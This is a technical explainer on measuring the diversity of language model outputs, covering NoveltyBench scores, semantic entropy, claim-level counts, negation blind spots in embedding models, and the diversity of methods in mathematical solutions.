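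The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different and trained the language model DeBERTa on 1,000 of them. On the remaining 100 pairs, the model matched the human label 79% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its "equivalent" labels that were right with the share of equivalent pairs it found, was 0.811. The paper's appendix gives the accuracy as 71%, but only 79% fits that F1 score on 100 pairs. An accuracy of 79% and an F1 score of 0.811 imply that the model correctly marked 45 pairs as equivalent and 34 as different, and got 21 wrong.

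Zhang, Diddee and colleagues also tested three older similarity scores on the 100 pairs. BLEU and ROUGE measure shared word sequences, and BERTScore matches the words of two texts by their vectors. The trained classifier had an AUC of 0.81, meaning that it scored a random equivalent pair higher than a random different pair 81% of the time. All three older scores did significantly worse, as did two OpenAI models that the team trained on the same labels. The team doesn't mention testing the cosine between sentence embeddings, so the comparison doesn't show whether that would have come close to the classifier.

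The 79% is probably a little too high, because the team seems to have used the same 100 pairs to choose both the classifier and its cutoff. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 86%.

### From pairs to a score

The classifier judges only pairs, so a sorting procedure turns its verdicts into groups:

1. The first answer starts a group.
2. The program compares each later answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing group.
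3. The answer joins the first group for which the classifier says "equivalent". If there is none, it starts a new group.

With cᵢ for the group of answer i, the first score is the number of groups among k answers:

distinct-k = |{c₁, c₂, …, c_k}|

Ten answers recommending Rome, Florence and Naples have a distinct-10 of 3, however they are divided among the three cities.

A count of groups can reward bad answers, so there is a second score, *utility*, which combines variety with quality. It imagines a user who reads answers one at a time and asks for another with probability p, which the team set to 0.8. An answer earns its quality score uᵢ, from 1 to 10, only if it belongs to a group that the user hasn't seen yet:

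utility-k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) uᵢ, summed over the answers i that start a new group

The quality scores come from a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The fraction in front scales the result so that ten different answers of quality 10 score 10.

If all the travel tips have quality 8 and the first Rome, Florence and Naples answers come in positions 1, 3 and 7, the sum of the weights is 1 + 0.64 + 0.26 = 1.90 and the utility is 3.41. If they come in positions 1, 2 and 3, the utility is 4.37. If all six Rome answers come first, then the three for Florence and then Naples, the utility is 2.50. Distinct-10 is 3 in every case because only the order of the answers changes.

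A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times has a utility of 2.24, the lowest possible when the first answer is perfect. Scores between 2 and 3 are therefore close to what a good model would get with no variety.

### What the models scored

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 models at temperature 1. Twelve of the models, including all those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini family, gave fewer than three distinct answers per prompt on average.

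| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model in the test, had by far the most distinct answers, but its utility of 2.81 was below GPT-4o's. Its average number of distinct answers and average utility imply that its new answers had an average quality between about 3.2, if every repeat came at the end of the ten, and about 5.2, if the repeats came as early as possible. The same calculation gives 6.6 to 9.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of the small model's variety therefore consisted of poor answers, which the classifier still counts as distinct. Gemma-2-2B had the highest utility of all 20 models, so a small model can also give answers that are both varied and useful.

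To compare models with people, eight members of the team answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly, people gave eight names, including Jumpy, Oolong and Greg, while GPT-4o gave Silver Mist three times, with small differences in spelling, and two names beginning with "Luna".

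The eight people gave more varied answers than most of the models. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues regard the variety of these people's answers as a rough lower bound on human variety, because all eight worked or studied at the same institution. However, people who know that a benchmark measures variety may try harder to be original.

The gap depended heavily on how the team prompted the models. Rewording the prompt each time, or telling the model to give unique answers, narrowed it only slightly. When the team gave each model its earlier answers and asked for a different one, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro all roughly matched the people.

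### Newer models and a repeat of the test

Published scores for newer models are scarce. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with a prompt that already asked for diverse answers. The model gave 3.39 distinct answers out of 8 on the prompts from real conversations and 4.70 on the curated ones. Telling it to write a random string first and use that string to choose an answer raised these scores to 5.25 and 6.19, and utility also rose. These scores can't go into the table above because they are out of 8 and come from a different prompt.

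*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) gives Qwen3-235B a NoveltyBench score of 3.89. The score is probably a utility, since most other entries in its column match the published utilities. The column is blank for Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 models.

Published NoveltyBench scores also differ by source. The leaderboard on the NoveltyBench website, dated March 2025, lists every distinct count exactly 1 higher than the final paper does (3.88 instead of 2.88 for GPT-4o), but the utilities are identical. A separate run supports the lower counts. In December 2025, the version of *NoveltyBench* in Inspect Evals, a collection of model tests that the UK government hosts, measured 2.62 distinct answers for GPT-4o mini, compared with 2.65 in the paper and 3.65 on the leaderboard. Its utility was 3.55 instead of 3.11, which Inspect Evals attributes to a smaller model for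 scoring quality. Utilities from different quality models are therefore not comparable.

### When the groups depend on the order

Sorting answers into groups by meaning assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Real judgments don't always follow this rule. Suppose the classifier matches "Visit Rome and Florence" with both "Visit Rome" and "Visit Florence", but doesn't match those two with each other. If the two single-city answers come first, there are two groups. If the combined answer comes first and "Visit Rome" comes second, they form one group. The program then compares "Visit Florence" with a random member of that group, so the same answers in the same order can produce either one group or two.

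The definition of functional equivalence also doesn't specify which answer is read first, and the order can matter. A reader may gain from the combined answer after reading only "Visit Rome", but gains little from reading them in the reverse order.

Semantic entropy has a similar weakness, because its value can depend on the order of the answers. To save time, Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with only the first member of each group. This is safe if any two answers that mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other. Strict two-way entailment has this property in logic, though a model's judgments of it may not. The looser rule doesn't have it. Suppose four answers give someone's birth as "the 1950s", 1951, 1954 and 1957. Each year entails the decade, but the years contradict one another. If "the 1950s" comes first, all the others join its group and the entropy is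 0. If a year comes first, there are three groups and the entropy is 1.04. The strict rule would make four groups in any order, with an entropy of 1.39.

These effects matter most for a single prompt and tend to cancel out over many. The repeat run for GPT-4o mini used new answers and new random comparisons for all 1,100 prompts, and the average changed by only 0.03. But both runs used the same classifier, so the repeat couldn't reveal the classifier's consistent errors.

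Such errors tend to raise low counts and lower high ones. As a rough model, suppose that each verdict has an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong. Ten answers with the same meaning would then count as 2.0 distinct answers on average. Ten answers with different meanings would count as only 5.5, because the classifier compares each new answer with every existing group, and a single false match merges it into one of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.76 and Llama-3.2-1B's 6.74 lie outside this range, so the classifier must do better on clear-cut pairs, such as near-copies. Still, the true gap between the least and most varied models may be larger than the gap between their scores.

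### Semantic entropy against the other measures

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) used semantic entropy to measure the range of a model's ideas. Answers with many different meanings suggest that the model is guessing when the question is factual, but may be what the user wants when the question is open. The paper found only weak correlations (−0.27 to 0.21) between the entropy and how well the finished solutions did their job, which supports treating varied answers to open questions as a range of ideas rather than as guessing.

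The experiments used three sets of tasks: MacGyver (solving practical problems with everyday objects), HypoGen (working out the reasoning behind a research idea) and BookMIA (writing a story between a given beginning and ending). At each step of a solution, the model wrote ten possible next steps, and entropy was calculated from groups of these. The program then added the most probable continuation to the solution and went on to the next step.

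The table gives the rank correlation between semantic entropy and four other measures of the same ten candidates. Each row shows the lowest and highest values among four models. If the measures agreed, the correlations would be strongly negative in the first two rows, because a higher cosine similarity or Self-BLEU means less variety, and strongly positive in the last two.

| Measure | MacGyver | HypoGen | BookMIA |
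|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity | −0.46 to −0.05 | −0.56 to −0.34 | −0.26 to −0.02 |
| Self-BLEU | −0.48 to 0.12 | −0.44 to −0.17 | −0.46 to −0.06 |
| Distinct-1 | −0.24 to 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.57 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Distinct-2 | −0.14 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.53 | −0.02 to 0.46 |

Most correlations had the expected sign, but none was strong. In the stories, semantic entropy correlated more strongly with Self-BLEU, which measures only wording, than with cosine similarity. For Llama 3.1 8B on the MacGyver problems, all three word-based measures had the wrong sign, so steps with more varied wording tended to have slightly fewer meanings.

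Tan and colleagues take the weak correlations as a sign that semantic entropy measures something the other measures don't. That may be partly true, but the correlations may also be weak because semantic entropy was close to its maximum. With ten candidates, it can't exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and the models' averages were mostly between 2.0 and 2.2. An entropy of 2.19 corresponds to about nine equally common groups among ten candidates, which leaves little variation for any other measure to correlate with.

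The results for Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode fit this explanation. As its average entropy fell from 2.19 on the stories to 2.02 on MacGyver and 1.72 on HypoGen, the correlation between entropy and mean cosine strengthened from −0.02 to −0.25 to −0.56. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit, because its correlation on the stories was only −0.11 even though its entropy there was only 1.89. Tan and colleagues had noticed the ceiling, and they gave the models the target idea in HypoGen because otherwise nearly every candidate would have formed its own group.

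Errors in grouping also weaken the correlations. Tan and colleagues tested six entailment models on 55 pairs of steps that three people had labelled and chose the most accurate, which was right on 78.1% of them. The worst was right on 47.2%, less than it would have scored by always answering "no".

Tan and colleagues also had people judge which of two models showed the broader range of ideas on 50 MacGyver problems. As in the earlier studies with human raters, measures of meaning did better than word counts. Semantic entropy agreed with the majority judgment at a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for mean cosine and 0.34 to 0.37 for the word-based measures. The lead over cosine is small for a sample of this size, and it depended on how the solutions were generated. When they computed semantic entropy along five different solution paths instead of one, its kappa fell to 0.48, even though the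 raters had judged the five-path solutions.

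## Counting distinct claims in the same responses

NoveltyBench treats each answer as one unit, which suits a riddle or a travel tip. But an essay about democracy makes dozens of claims, and two essays can share most of them and differ on a few. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts claims instead of answers. It measures what it calls epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a set of responses. A 2026 revision covers 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families. It also scores the same responses by mean cosine similarity, and the two measures lead to different conclusions about whether models are becoming more varied.

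### From responses to meaning classes

The method has four steps:

1. Each model answers 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, such as K-pop and the Berlin Wall. The prompts are templates like "write me an essay about" the topic. The model answers every prompt twice, once from memory and once with *retrieval*, meaning that the prompt includes passages from web pages. This gives about 1.7 million responses.
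2. The language model Llama 3.1 70B reads each response three sentences at a time and lists the separate claims about the topic. This gives about 70 million claims, or 42 per response.
3. A program takes the claims one by one and uses a Sentence-BERT model to find the six most similar earlier claims. A smaller model trained to judge entailment checks each of the six in both directions. The new claim joins the meaning class of its best match, or starts a class if nothing matches.
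4. The score is the effective number of classes, exp(H), the same formula as for the four metaphors.

The embeddings in step 3 only choose which pairs of claims to check. An average set, for one model, one topic and one setting, has about 8,400 claims. Checking every pair in both directions would take 70 million judgments, while checking only each claim's six nearest neighbours takes about 100,000. In a trial on 50,000 claims, 98.4% of the matches among the ten nearest claims were also among the nearest six. The trial couldn't detect matches beyond the tenth-nearest claim.

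Wright and colleagues estimated the error rates with a language model as judge, after comparing its verdicts with human labels:

| Step | What the judge measured | Result | Match with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Faithfulness of a claim to the text, from 1 to 5 | 4.69 | correlation 0.60 |
| Splitting | Claims missed per three sentences | 0.25 | correlation 0.68 |
| Grouping | Cohesion of a class, from 1 to 5 | 4.17 | correlation 0.68 |
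| Grouping | Ungrouped claims that belonged in a class | 13.8% | F1 score 0.835 |

On the cohesion scale, 4 means that most of the claims in a class share at least one piece of information. The human cohesion labels were not very reliable, since two people's ratings had a correlation of only 0.44 before a third person settled their disagreements. Some of the 13.8% probably comes from the strict rule and not from mistakes by the entailment model. The judge accepted a claim into a class if it had the same core information plus some extra detail, but two-way entailment puts "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate classes.

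The program breaks up any class with more than 100 claims by clustering the embeddings. This could also raise the count by splitting a very common claim into several classes.

### Why the samples are cut to equal coverage

Comparing the same number of claims from each model favours repetitive models. A small sample will include all the distinct claims a repetitive model makes, but miss many of those a varied model would make.

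Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they deal with it by estimating *coverage*. For claims, coverage is the share of everything the model would write that belongs to classes already in the sample. Claims that occur only once are the clue, because many of them suggest that many more have not turned up yet. With n for the number of claims, f₁ for the number of classes that occur once and f₂ for the number that occur twice,

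coverage = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Suppose two models each make 20 claims about the Berlin Wall. Model A makes four different claims five times each. Model B makes ten claims once each and five others twice each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct claims | 4 | 15 |
| Effective number | 4 | 14.1 |
| Coverage | 1 | 0.525 |

Model A has no claims that occur only once, so its sample is complete. The chance that Model B's next claim is new is 47.5%. If B draws at random from a list of equally common claims, the list would need about 27 claims to produce that chance. B's true range would then be nearly seven times A's, but its effective number of claims is only 3.5 times A's.

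Reducing A's sample to the same coverage as B's fixes most of this. Three claims drawn from A's twenty have an expected coverage of 0.53 and an average effective number of about 2.3, so the ratio becomes about 6.

The effect can be very large in real data. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, give counts of beetles at two sites in Costa Rica. Collectors found 140 species among 976 beetles in second-growth forest, with 70 species seen only once, and 112 species among 237 beetles in old-growth forest, with 84 seen only once. The formula gives coverage of 93% and 65% respectively. Cutting the second-growth sample to 65% coverage leaves about 55 beetles, which would contain about 30 species. The old-growth forest therefore has fewer species in the full samples but almost four times as many at equal coverage. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) also recommend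 comparing effective numbers at equal coverage rather than equal effort.

Wright and colleagues cut each model's claims on a topic to the lowest coverage that any model reached. As a baseline, they used the claims in the top 40 Google results for the topic. That sample usually had much lower coverage than the models' samples, and they didn't cut the models' samples to match it, so the comparison understates how varied the web pages are.

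Comparing models at equal coverage doesn't correct for grouping errors. If the program wrongly left two of Model A's claims ungrouped, one from each of two classes, A's effective number would rise from 4 to 5.1 and its coverage would fall to 0.9. The program may make more of these errors when a model words the same claim in many ways, which would make that model look more diverse than it is.

### Two measures on the same responses

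For the comparison, Wright and colleagues embedded each whole response with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and averaged the cosine similarities between responses on the same topic. Jiang and colleagues had used the same method with a different embedding model.

| | Effective number of claims | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models | More diverse in every family except Qwen | Little change, except for Gemma 1 and GPT-5 |
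| Model size | Small models 219 higher than medium ones, large models 186 lower | No visible difference |
| Retrieval | About 657 higher, from a base of 940 | No visible difference |
| Web pages | More diverse than every model | More diverse than every model |

GPT-5 had the highest effective number of any model, averaging 2,621 over topics, compared with 3,110 for the web pages. GPT-5's figure was more than five times GPT-4o's. The mean cosine fell by 0.2 from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which is a large drop. So the measures agree about the biggest differences and disagree only about smaller ones.

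The table gives only a rough comparison. The cosine results come from reading a plot, while Wright and colleagues tested the effects of size and retrieval on the claim count with statistical models. The two sets of results also differ in unit (responses or claims), formula (an average or an effective number) and sampling. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 uses only the first 256 word pieces of a text, while the responses could run to 2,100 tokens. Unless Wright and colleagues changed that setting, the cosines mostly compare the openings of the responses.

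There is some evidence that the gain from retrieval is real. Wright and colleagues averaged the results within 13 groups of topics, one for each of 12 countries and one for general topics. Retrieval added more claims for the groups whose web pages were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73.

The result for model size is harder to interpret. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more, which narrows what they write. But the count doesn't check whether claims are true, so an invented date adds a meaning class just as a little-known fact does. If small models make more mistakes, some of their extra diversity comes from errors. Wright and colleagues say that diversity should be read alongside factuality, but they don't measure factuality.

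### Grouping claims by embedding alone

Wright and colleagues also grouped the claims without the entailment model, using embeddings and a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN. It links claims that lie within a set distance of each other and puts all connected claims into one class. The average cohesion of the classes was 3.48, compared with 4.17 with the entailment model, but only 0.4% of the ungrouped claims belonged in a class, compared with 13.8%. The embeddings merge too many claims, which lowers the diversity score, while the entailment rule merges too few, which raises it. Wright and colleagues chose the DBSCAN settings to give a similar number of classes and didn't tune them further. They report the quality of these classes, but not whether the models would have ranked differently.

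Their example of the problem is "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory". Its cosine with its denial is 0.94. For comparison, here are the cosines of plain word counts, which use no embedding model:

| Compared with the original | Embedding cosine | Word-count cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "Claude Shannon is not the father of information theory" | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "Claude Shannon is the father of quantum theory" | 0.805 | 0.875 |

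The original has eight different words and the denial has the same eight plus "not", so the word-count cosine is 8/√(8 × 9) ≈ 0.94. The embedding model separates this pair no better than counting words does. Replacing "information" with "quantum" changes the topic and lowers the embedding cosine to 0.805, which is still high for a true claim and a false one. If DBSCAN's distance was one minus the cosine, the setting of 0.2 would link both altered claims to the original.

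Longer sentences make the problem worse, because one word is a smaller part of the text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence saying that funding may be available for a grants programme. With "not" added, the sentence still had a cosine of 0.98 with the original. A version that differed in two words but still said funding may be available had a lower cosine, 0.96.

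### Negation in current embedding models

Newer embedding models still have this weakness, though its size depends heavily on the test. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took pairs of sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent and added a negated copy of the first sentence. On average, eight models from the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families placed the paraphrase closer to the first sentence than they placed the negated copy 77% of the time. When people had rated the pair as only roughly similar, the negated copy was closer about half the time.

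On a harder test, the models had to pick the one true paraphrase out of three candidates that combined negations with antonyms. They averaged 59%, where guessing would give 33%. Cao then used 200 training examples to give more weight to the coordinates that best separated paraphrases from negations, which raised the average to 74% without changing the models. The vectors therefore contain information about negation, but it has little effect on ordinary cosine similarity.

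Embedding models also struggle with negation in search. The NevIR benchmark gives a model two queries that differ by a negation and two documents, one for each query. *NSFL* (2026) reports that BGE-large ranked the documents correctly for both queries in 25.6% of cases and E5-base in 19.1%, compared with the 25% expected from random ranking.

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) reports the most extreme result. Each test has an original text, a near-copy with one fact changed, such as a magnesium surface becoming a beryllium one, and a rewrite that keeps all the facts. A small embedding model placed the near-copy closer to the original in 99.58% of 8,327 tests. However, the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, and the model's bias toward the near-copy grew with the length of the rewrite, so the test doesn't measure insensitivity to facts alone. Retraining on such examples raised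 the share of tests in which the model placed the rewrite closer from 0.42% to 29.37%, but lowered its score for finding texts with the same content in a large collection from 98.8% to 88.4%.

### Separating wording from meaning

People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, and paraphrase it by changing most of the words. A test that compares natural reversals with natural paraphrases therefore mixes the effects of meaning and wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated these effects by writing four variants of each instruction, one for each combination of same or opposite meaning and similar or different words.

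Frias tested nine configurations of embedding models. When the comparison used only close-worded reversals and distant paraphrases, 13 of 18 results had an AUC of exactly 0, so every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every paraphrase. With the wording balanced, the AUC for distinguishing the same meaning from the opposite one ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, where 0.5 is chance. The two strongest models reached 0.79 to 0.90 when the variants shared most of their words with the original. The better models' scores therefore do reflect a reversal, but differences in wording can hide it. The test had only ten pairs of each kind per task, and one person labelled them.

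Embedding models may miss some other changes in meaning more often than negation. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) edited English sentences in four ways and tested whether embedding models still matched a translation in another language to the original instead of the edited version. Across more than 275 languages, the models detected an added negation more easily than a swap of who did what to whom, an antonym or a more general word. In one collection, accuracy was 16% lower for paragraphs than for sentences, although the edit still changed only one sentence. Lists of facts often contain claims that differ in a name, a role or a date, and these differences may make an embedding-based score understate diversity more than denials do.

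Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, found that models also differ in how they respond to the word "not" itself. They inserted either "not" or an article at random places in sentences. A Dutch model separated the two kinds of edit almost perfectly on short Dutch texts, while the older FastText vectors moved less for "not" than for an article. Many of the edited sentences were ungrammatical, so the results may partly reflect how each model handles ungrammatical text.

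### Whether Euclidean distance does better

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, tested 18 measures on small edits to programs and to programming questions from Stack Overflow. For the questions, they compared embedding cosines with GPT-4o's ratings of similarity from 0 to 1:

| Change to the question | Cosine, all-mpnet-base-v2 | GPT-4o rating |
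|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Antonyms | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| French translation | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Unrelated question | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The embedding model scored negated questions as more similar to the originals than questions reworded with synonyms. GPT-4o gave the two kinds clearly different scores, although its score of 0.27 for unrelated questions is odd, and a later experiment in the paper gives 0.00.

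Nikiema and colleagues also report that replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, improved results by 24% to 66%. That can't be an improvement in ranking if the vectors have length 1, because then

‖u − v‖ = √(2(1 − cos(u, v)))

The distance falls whenever the cosine rises, so both put every list of pairs in the same order. The 24% to 66% comes from CodeBERT, an embedding model for computer code, and from these average scores, with Euclidean distance converted to a similarity:

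| Pair of programs | Ideal score | Cosine | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same program, superficial edits | high | 0.998 | 0.688 |
| Same task, different languages | high | 0.992 | 0.595 |
| Small edit that changes the behaviour | low | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| Different tasks | low | 0.966 | 0.331 |

The 24% is the drop from 0.999 to 0.758, and the 66% is the drop from 0.966 to 0.331. Both drops are for pairs that should score low, but pairs that should score high also dropped, by 31% and 40%. The four rows are in the same order in both columns, so programs that behave differently after a small edit still score as the most similar.

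Nikiema and colleagues' results count against their suggestion that Euclidean distance helps because it keeps the lengths of the vectors, which cosine discards. The dot product also keeps the lengths, but its scores for CodeBERT are identical to the cosine scores, which suggests that the vectors had length 1. They also found that Euclidean distance made almost no difference for the text embeddings.

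Euclidean distance can still change a diversity score, because an average depends on the size of each distance, not just the order of the pairs. In the earlier example of ten answers, the two-group set and the spread set both had a mean cosine of 0.80. Their mean Euclidean distances are 0.47 and 0.63, so the set with ten distinct answers now scores higher. The square root helps here by giving small differences more weight. But if a denial has a higher cosine with an answer than a paraphrase does, it is still closer to that answer in Euclidean distance.

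### What each measure costs and misses

Mean cosine requires one embedding per response. Counting claims requires a 70-billion-parameter model to split every response into claims, and then about 744 million entailment checks. Wright and colleagues estimate that running those checks with GPT-5 instead of their small entailment model would cost about $44,640. At the same rate, the 100,000 or so checks for a single answer set, from one model on one topic, would cost about $6, plus the cost of splitting the responses.

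A more serious problem is that the claim count depends on how the splitter divides the text. Suppose a model knows four facts about the Berlin Wall and mentions two in each response. If the splitter separates them, there are four meaning classes. If it leaves each pair as one claim, there can be six, because four facts make six different pairs and no pair entails another. Wright and colleagues tried three prompts for the splitter and chose the one that produced the most faithful claims. That prompt missed 0.25 claims per three sentences, compared with 0.06 for the simplest prompt. They don't report whether another prompt would have changed the ranking of the models.

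Embeddings remain good at broad grouping. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) compares embedding models with language models on standard benchmarks. On clustering, the embedding model SFR-2 scored 66.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.6. On rating sentence similarity, the best embedding model scored 88.8 and Gemini scored 88.5. For checking whether responses cover different subjects, cosine similarity is probably good enough and far cheaper than a language model.

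Cosine similarity can also reflect differences in tone, order and emphasis, which a list of claims leaves out. Two essays that make the same twenty claims about nuclear weapons would have the same meaning classes, even if one were a warning and the other a neutral history. Some texts contain few claims to count, and Wright and colleagues removed the creative-writing prompts before they began.

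## Different wording or a different method in mathematical solutions

Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem end in the same answer and may repeat most of the same facts, yet still use different methods. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested whether diversity measures can tell a new method from a new write-up of an old one. Their June study calls the variety of methods among correct solutions to one problem *approach-level diversity*. Two solutions take different approaches if they clearly differ in at least one of these:

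- the mathematical tools, such as algebra instead of geometry
- the way the solution sets up the problem, such as defining a helper function instead of substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as working with coordinates instead of with the shapes themselves

Changes in wording, notation or layout don't count.

Using different approaches to a problem can improve accuracy. Lee and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, write 16 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. That answer was right 58.1% of the time when all 16 solutions used one approach and 64.9% when they used four.

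### Labels from people

Lee and colleagues collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. In a preliminary sorting, they judged that half of the pairs shared an approach. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, then labelled the pairs, two to each pair. The two annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs, compared with about 50% if they had guessed. Agreement was 91% for algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability, so people don't always agree on what makes an approach different. Lee and colleagues settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves.

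They compared these labels with cosine distance and with a word-sequence distance, which is one minus the Jaccard overlap of two-word runs. In one of their examples, solutions A and B both use the discriminant, which shows how many real roots a quadratic equation has, but carry out the algebra differently. Solution C uses another method but shares notation with B. Both distances are larger between A and B than between B and C.

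For example, suppose a problem asks for the value of k for which the line y = 2x + k touches the parabola y = x² at one point.

- A: x² − 2x − k = 0 has one root if 4 + 4k = 0, hence k = −1.
- B: Set x² = 2x + k. The discriminant 4 + 4k is zero, so k = −1.
- C: Set x² = 2x + k. The slope 2x is 2, so x = 1 and k = −1.

Solutions A and B use the same method, finding the k that leaves a single root, while C compares slopes. If each number and symbol counts as a word, A and B share 4 of 29 two-word sequences, a distance of 0.86. B and C share 8 of 26, a smaller distance of 0.69, even though their methods differ.

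### Shared text and paraphrase

Lee and colleagues trace such errors to two causes. One is text that most correct solutions contain whatever their approach, such as the restated problem, the first steps and the format of the answer. To measure this, they found, for each word of a solution, the share of correct solutions to the same problem that contain it, and averaged these shares. The median over problems was 61.2%, which overstates how much of the mathematics the solutions share because it includes words like "the". Both distances were much worse at separating approaches on the problems above the median, although each half had only ten problems.

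The other cause is paraphrase. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. After these small rewrites, pairs with the same approach were further apart than the original pairs with different approaches. Changing the whole presentation as well added little to the distance. The test is somewhat biased against the distance measures, because the pairs with different approaches kept their original wording. It shows that rewording can change the distance more than a different method does, but it doesn't show that this is usual.

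### A language model that sorts solutions

To test more problems than people could label, Lee and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort the correct solutions to each problem by approach. The model sorted up to eight solutions at a time, and a final round merged groups that shared an approach. Early prompts produced too many groups, because the model separated solutions that differed only in notation, formatting or a final check. The final prompt tells the model to merge whenever a difference is unclear.

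This judge matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It matched 62 of the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed, but only 6 of the 16 disputed ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also reached 85%, but it matched 57 of the agreed pairs and 11 of the disputed ones. With 80 pairs, the 95% interval around 85% runs from about 76% to 91%.

### One approach more or less

Many problems have only one sensible approach, so the main test needed problems with several. GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches to each candidate problem, a small model tried to solve the problem with each, and GPT-5.2 checked that the successful approaches differed from one another. About a third of 7,500 competition problems had at least three different approaches that worked. Lee and colleagues kept 469 of these problems for testing.

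Three language models then wrote 32 solutions to each problem. In each comparison, a diversity measure scores two sets of four correct solutions, one of which contains one more approach than the other. The measure succeeds if it gives the set with more approaches the higher score. The last column below follows from dividing the four solutions as evenly as possible among the approaches.

| Tier | Approaches in the two sets | Pairs with the same approach, out of six |
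|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 6 and 2 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 1 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 0 |

Lee and colleagues tested word-sequence distance, Self-BLEU, cosine distance, the share of distinct equations, and a measure that has a language model split solutions into steps and compares the steps' embeddings. The measures did well in Tier 1 and much worse in Tiers 2 and 3. The pattern was the same with four other embedding models, two of them trained on computer code, and also on a set of olympiad problems.

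Part of this drop comes from averaging over pairs. Suppose pairs with different approaches are, on average, g further apart than pairs with the same approach. The mean distances of the two sets then differ by 4g/6 in Tier 1 but only g/6 in Tiers 2 and 3, so any average over pairs would be worse at telling the sets apart in the higher tiers. But the distances were also mediocre on single pairs, where cosine was the weakest and comparing steps was no better than counting shared two-word runs. The samples were also smaller than 469, because only 57 to 178 problems per model and tier had solutions with enough different approaches.

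### Rewarding a diversity score

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times and makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. In mathematics the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Models trained this way tend to give fewer kinds of answer, so researchers have added diversity scores to the reward.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses the determinant of the table of cosine similarities between answers. For two answers with cosine s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 for copies and 1 for vectors at right angles. In a larger group, one exact copy makes the determinant 0 however varied the other answers are. The reward uses the logarithm of the determinant, which would then be minus infinity, so the method first adds 1 to each diagonal cell of the table.

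They compared this reward with mean pairwise distance on a request to recommend a city. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Reward | Cities in 100 recommendations | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Quality and mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 3.0 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 4.6 |

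When the reward was the mean distance, 85% of the recommendations went to two cities. The same failure occurs in Mironov and Prokhorenkova's example of points stacked in the corners of a square.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, propose two rewards for mathematics. The textual reward is one minus a solution's average BLEU overlap with the other solutions in the group. The equation reward is the share of a solution's formulas that appear in no other solution in the group. If a solution has five formulas and two also appear in other solutions, it earns 3/5.

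Lee and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with each of these rewards and estimated how many approaches to expect in 16 correct solutions. If 60 of 64 correct solutions use one approach and 4 use another, a random 16 will include the rarer approach 69% of the time, so the expected number of approaches is 1.69. The judge is GPT-5.2 except where the table names Claude.

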